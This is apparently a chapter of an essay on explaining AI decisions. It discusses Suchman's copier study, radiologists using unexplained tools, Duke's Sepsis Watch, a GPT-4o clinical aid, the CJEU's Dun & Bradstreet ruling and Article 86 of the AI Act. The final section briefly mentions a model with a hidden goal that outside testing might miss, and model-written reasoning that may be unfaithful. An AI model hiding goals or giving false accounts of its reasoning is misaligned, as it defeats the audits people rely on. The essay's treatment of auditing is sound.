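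The program asked users about the original and the copies they wanted, chose a plan for the job and displayed it step by step. It went to the next step when sensors detected the expected change in the machine, such as a closed cover. Suchman arranged her transcripts in four columns: what users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, what they did that it could detect, what the machine then did or displayed, and the designers' reason for that response. She could then see where the users' understanding differed from the designers' assumptions.

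One pair wanted five copies of a bound document. The plan was to copy each page once to make an unbound master, then make the five copies from that. The program displayed an overview of the whole procedure at the start. When a single sheet came out, one of the pair said, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." Nothing had gone wrong, but the screen displayed only the next instruction, which doesn't help someone who thinks the last step has failed. Suchman calls this kind of trouble a false alarm.

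In another session, the users wanted four copies of a multi-page document. One of them put only the first page in the feeder, although the instructions asked for all the pages. The sensors detected paper, and the machine made four copies. "So it made four of the first?" she asked. The screen showed that the copies were finished, which she took as a yes, so she put in page two. She waited for the machine to copy it, but the program could not continue until she emptied the feeder. If a researcher had given her a questionnaire after the first four copies, she would probably have reported no problems.

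Suchman concluded that designers had confused plans with actions. A plan has to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and an account given afterwards leaves out the improvising that made the plan work. People use plans as one resource among others. The reasons people give for what they did are incomplete in the same way, so it would be unfair to hold chatbots' explanations to a standard of completeness that human ones don't meet.

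Her recordings show what kinds of trouble occur, but not how often, since she picked difficult jobs and inexperienced users. They also include successes, as when one pair repeated a job with a different setting and the program skipped the steps they had already done, because it checked the machine's state from the last step backwards. A fixed plan can work well with good sensors. A chatbot can also learn much more about what its user is thinking than the copier could, because someone can type "so it made four of the first?" and be corrected. But people type what they are unsure about and seldom mention what they take for granted, so someone who asks about last night's rice may not say that the kitchen was heated.

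### Explaining as a joint activity

When people talk face to face, they constantly check whether they have understood each other. Suchman quotes a consultation, recorded by Richard Frankel, in which a doctor asked whether a patient had ever had palpitations. The patient said no, and added that their feet didn't hurt but sometimes swelled. The doctor realised that the patient didn't know the word and explained that it meant the heart beating very fast. The patient said no again. A questionnaire would have recorded the same answer both times, although only the second was reliable.

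Suchman also describes a 1982 study by Julie Burke of people giving instructions for assembling a toy water pump. When they couldn't interact with the person doing the assembly, they tended to explain too much, apparently to head off every possible problem. Face to face, they said little at first, then watched and added what was needed. Whether the two people could interact mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. So communicating in writing need not prevent chatbots from explaining things well.

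Tim Miller drew on decades of such research in a 2019 review, influential in explainable AI, to argue that people usually want contrastive explanations that give a few relevant causes rather than a complete list. He also treated explaining as a social process, in which what one person says depends on what they think the other believes. In 2021 Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues went further and described explanations as co-constructed. The explainer monitors the listener's understanding and adjusts the amount of help, and the listener steers the explanation with questions, objections and nods.

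This fits the weak reading of Pafla and colleagues' claim that what needs explaining takes shape during use, since two people can work out together which question matters and how much detail to go into. But they can also agree on a wrong explanation.

*Localizing the Political Power of Technological Objects*, by Klowait at Paderborn, brings together several studies of conversations with machines. In one, an automated telephone interviewer used a human voice, and many people mistook it for a person. But it took turns so rigidly that the survey came to resemble an interrogation. For a 2024 study, Klowait and colleagues built a conversational AI that monitored people's signs of understanding and adapted its explanations. It worked well only when people treated it as a partner in building the explanation, which depended partly on the screen layout and their assumptions about the system.

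Klowait also criticises affordance theory, on which Pafla and colleagues rely, for suggesting that technology shapes behaviour without people having to interpret it. The criticism is a useful warning against assuming that people will take up the possibilities a design offers, but it doesn't defeat the theory, because an affordance is only a possibility for action. In the experiment with the invented assistant Theta, for example, most participants never opened a link. The log could show this, but a recording of two people deciding together whether to open one might have shown why.

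### What radiologists did with unexplained results

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours in the departments, watched over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Each department had an AI tool based on neural networks. The radiologists made their own judgment before looking at the tool's result. The tool gave no reasons, and its result usually differed from theirs.

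| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's result | Circles on a CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | An age in years and months |
| What radiologists could check it against | Detailed scans they could scroll through, and often earlier ones | Mammograms, earlier images and health records | One x-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| Time pressure | High | Extreme: over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | High |
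| Use of the result | Regularly worked into the final judgment | Mostly dismissed after a quick look | Rarely changed the judgment |

In all three departments, the unexplained results at first made the radiologists less certain. The lung specialists responded by investigating each mark the tool made. They zoomed in, changed the contrast, followed the tissue from one slice of the scan to the next and looked for the same spot on older scans. The tool marked three areas that one specialist hadn't considered suspicious. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. When the tool broke down one afternoon, a colleague put a case aside and phoned a technician because she didn't want to finish the case without the tool.

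These radiologists found out whether there was a nodule at a marked spot, which was what they needed to know, without learning why the tool had marked it. This supports Pafla and colleagues' emphasis on checking, but the radiologists checked by examining the scan, and none of them changed an image to see whether the tool's circle would move. As with the loan classifier, access to independent evidence about the case probably matters more than the ability to explore how the system responds.

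The bone specialists had little to investigate beyond comparing the x-ray with the textbook again, and they usually came to the same conclusion as before. They were used to working in whole years, so a result of 11 years and 8 months didn't fit their categories. One of them said she couldn't have justified such a figure to anyone. Another wondered whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, which she thought deserved less weight than the fingers. A saliency map might well have answered that question, but the hospital had not installed the technique, though it was available for this tool.

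Lebovitz and colleagues still want tools that are easier to interpret, but they expect explanations to help only people who have the time and motivation to use them. The departments they studied differed in tasks, images and workloads all at once, so the study can't establish which difference mattered most. It also doesn't show that the lung specialists' diagnoses became more accurate, because the researchers had no long-term results for the patients, and dismissing the tool may sometimes have been the right decision.

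### A sepsis tool that nobody explained

Duke University's hospital took another approach with Sepsis Watch, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe the two-and-a-half-year project in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. They were on the team that built the tool, so they had an interest in its success, but an independently funded anthropologist contributed 27 interviews and over 30 hours of observation.

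The tool calculates a risk score every hour for each adult patient. The team did not deliberately try to explain the scores. Doctors don't agree on how to define sepsis, and the standard treatment is the same whatever the cause, so the team thought that reasons for the scores would be of limited use. It also pointed out that doctors rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work.

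The team concentrated on what should happen after a warning. An earlier system had shown pop-ups more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the pop-ups. With Sepsis Watch, a specially trained nurse checks the scores on a tablet and phones the doctor in the emergency department about each high-risk patient. The nurse moves the patient to the treatment list only if the doctor agrees. This check is essential because only about one in five patients above the high-risk threshold had sepsis.

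To earn the staff's trust, the team tested the tool on the hospital's own data and presented cases where it had failed as well as where it had succeeded. Nurses and doctors helped to design it, and some used it for three months before it affected any patient. A one-page fact sheet gave the tool's accuracy, said that it couldn't give reasons for its scores, and warned against using it in intensive care, where nobody had tested it. The team also registered a clinical trial and talked openly about switching the tool off if care didn't improve. Staff may have trusted the scores too much in the first weeks, but they adjusted with experience.

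People could question a warning, knew who was responsible for the tool and could see under what conditions it might fail, which is much of what Pafla and colleagues ask for. The case is good evidence that a hospital can adopt a tool without an explanation of its internal workings. The trial was still under way, so there was no evidence yet that patients did better. The comparison with laboratory tests is also weak because a laboratory specialist knows how a blood test works and can investigate odd results, even if the doctor who ordered it does not. Nobody at Duke could do the same for an individual risk score.

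*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues the opposite, that designers should let medical staff understand how AI models reach their recommendations. Staff could then examine the reasoning, decide whether to change their own judgment and get better at their work. The example of the lung specialists suggests that people can engage critically with a result without knowing the reasoning behind it. But they could do so only because their scans were detailed enough, and the bone specialists could not.

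Both hospital studies predate current language models. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues reported on a tool based on GPT-4o at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool read clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with written comments if it found a possible problem. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. According to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

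Like Sepsis Watch, the tool interrupted staff while they were with patients, and the clinics trained and coached them to use it. But it also gave reasons in fluent text, which Sepsis Watch didn't. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool, so it doesn't show whether the reasons added anything to the warning. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, was a partner in the study. To find out what the reasons added, the clinics could show some staff only the coloured signal, and film a few consultations to see what people do with the comments.

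### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A patient or customer usually has fewer ways to check a decision than a doctor does, and may learn only that they were refused. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, despite the refusal.

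Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The firm argued that it had a trade secret to protect. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the firm had already said enough. The woman challenged that decision before a court in Vienna, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the law required.

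In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU began by interpreting the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the regulation use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. In English and German, the word can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The court decided that these meanings complement one another. It then reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

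The judges therefore recognised a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. A company can't satisfy this right by providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even a simple formula can mislead, as the weight for age did in the clinic's score for chest pain.

The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Suppose the firm told her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. She could check whether the firm had the right date, and if it did, she could argue that the length of time was a poor reason to refuse her.

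This comes close to the embodied account, since the test of an explanation is what the person can do with it. But the ruling doesn't entitle her to try out changes herself. The firm can choose which variations to mention and might leave out an embarrassing one. A form where she could change her details and see the new result would give her more control, but it would also make the score easier to manipulate.

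The ruling is limited because this part of the GDPR applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In a German case in 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. A chatbot's advice about rice would not normally qualify, because the person who asked decides whether to follow it.

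### Article 86

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which people take part. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. A person affected by the decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

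Under the 2024 text, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86. Whether someone can rely on Article 86 in December 2026 therefore depends on the final form of that change and on whether a right tied to high-risk systems can take effect before the rules that define those systems.

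If the article applied to the waiting room where Kai held ticket 18, he could ask the clinic what part the assistant had played in moving others ahead of him. The clinic, not the program, would have the duty to answer, and it could do so without describing the assistant's internals. That agrees with Pafla and colleagues' view that someone has to be accountable for a system. But Kai would get his answer individually and probably much later. Neither law requires an explanation like Mae's, which she gave to the whole room at once, while people could still go back to their seats.

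### When a court needs to look inside

The words "actually applied" in the ruling effectively require an explanation to be faithful. An unfaithful explanation, however clear and polite, could lead a customer to object to the wrong thing. This is a realistic worry, because the firm's information in the Austrian case didn't match the result. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to the woman, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the firm's account.

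That request involved other people's data as well as possible trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company that objects on these grounds must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria can't have a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. So a judge may need to examine the formula, even though it would be of no use to the customer.

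A language model's formula would not explain its decision, even to the judge, because it has too many weights to read. The reasons the model gives may also be wrong. Investigators could start with the exact version of the model, its instructions and the data it received, then run the case many times with one fact changed. This would often show whether a detail such as an address affected the decision, and it would take much less work than tracing a circuit inside the model.

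Such tests cover only changes that someone thinks of trying. In the model with the hidden goal, they would probably have missed one of the two sources of the chocolate habit. A regulator that orders a company to remove a bias might therefore need evidence from inside the model to check whether the company has succeeded. Google's accidental training penalty is another reason not to rely on the model's written reasoning instead. Pafla and colleagues accept that auditors need methods that look inside the model. People who use their legal right to an explanation may need these methods too, if only so that someone else can check whether what they were told is true.
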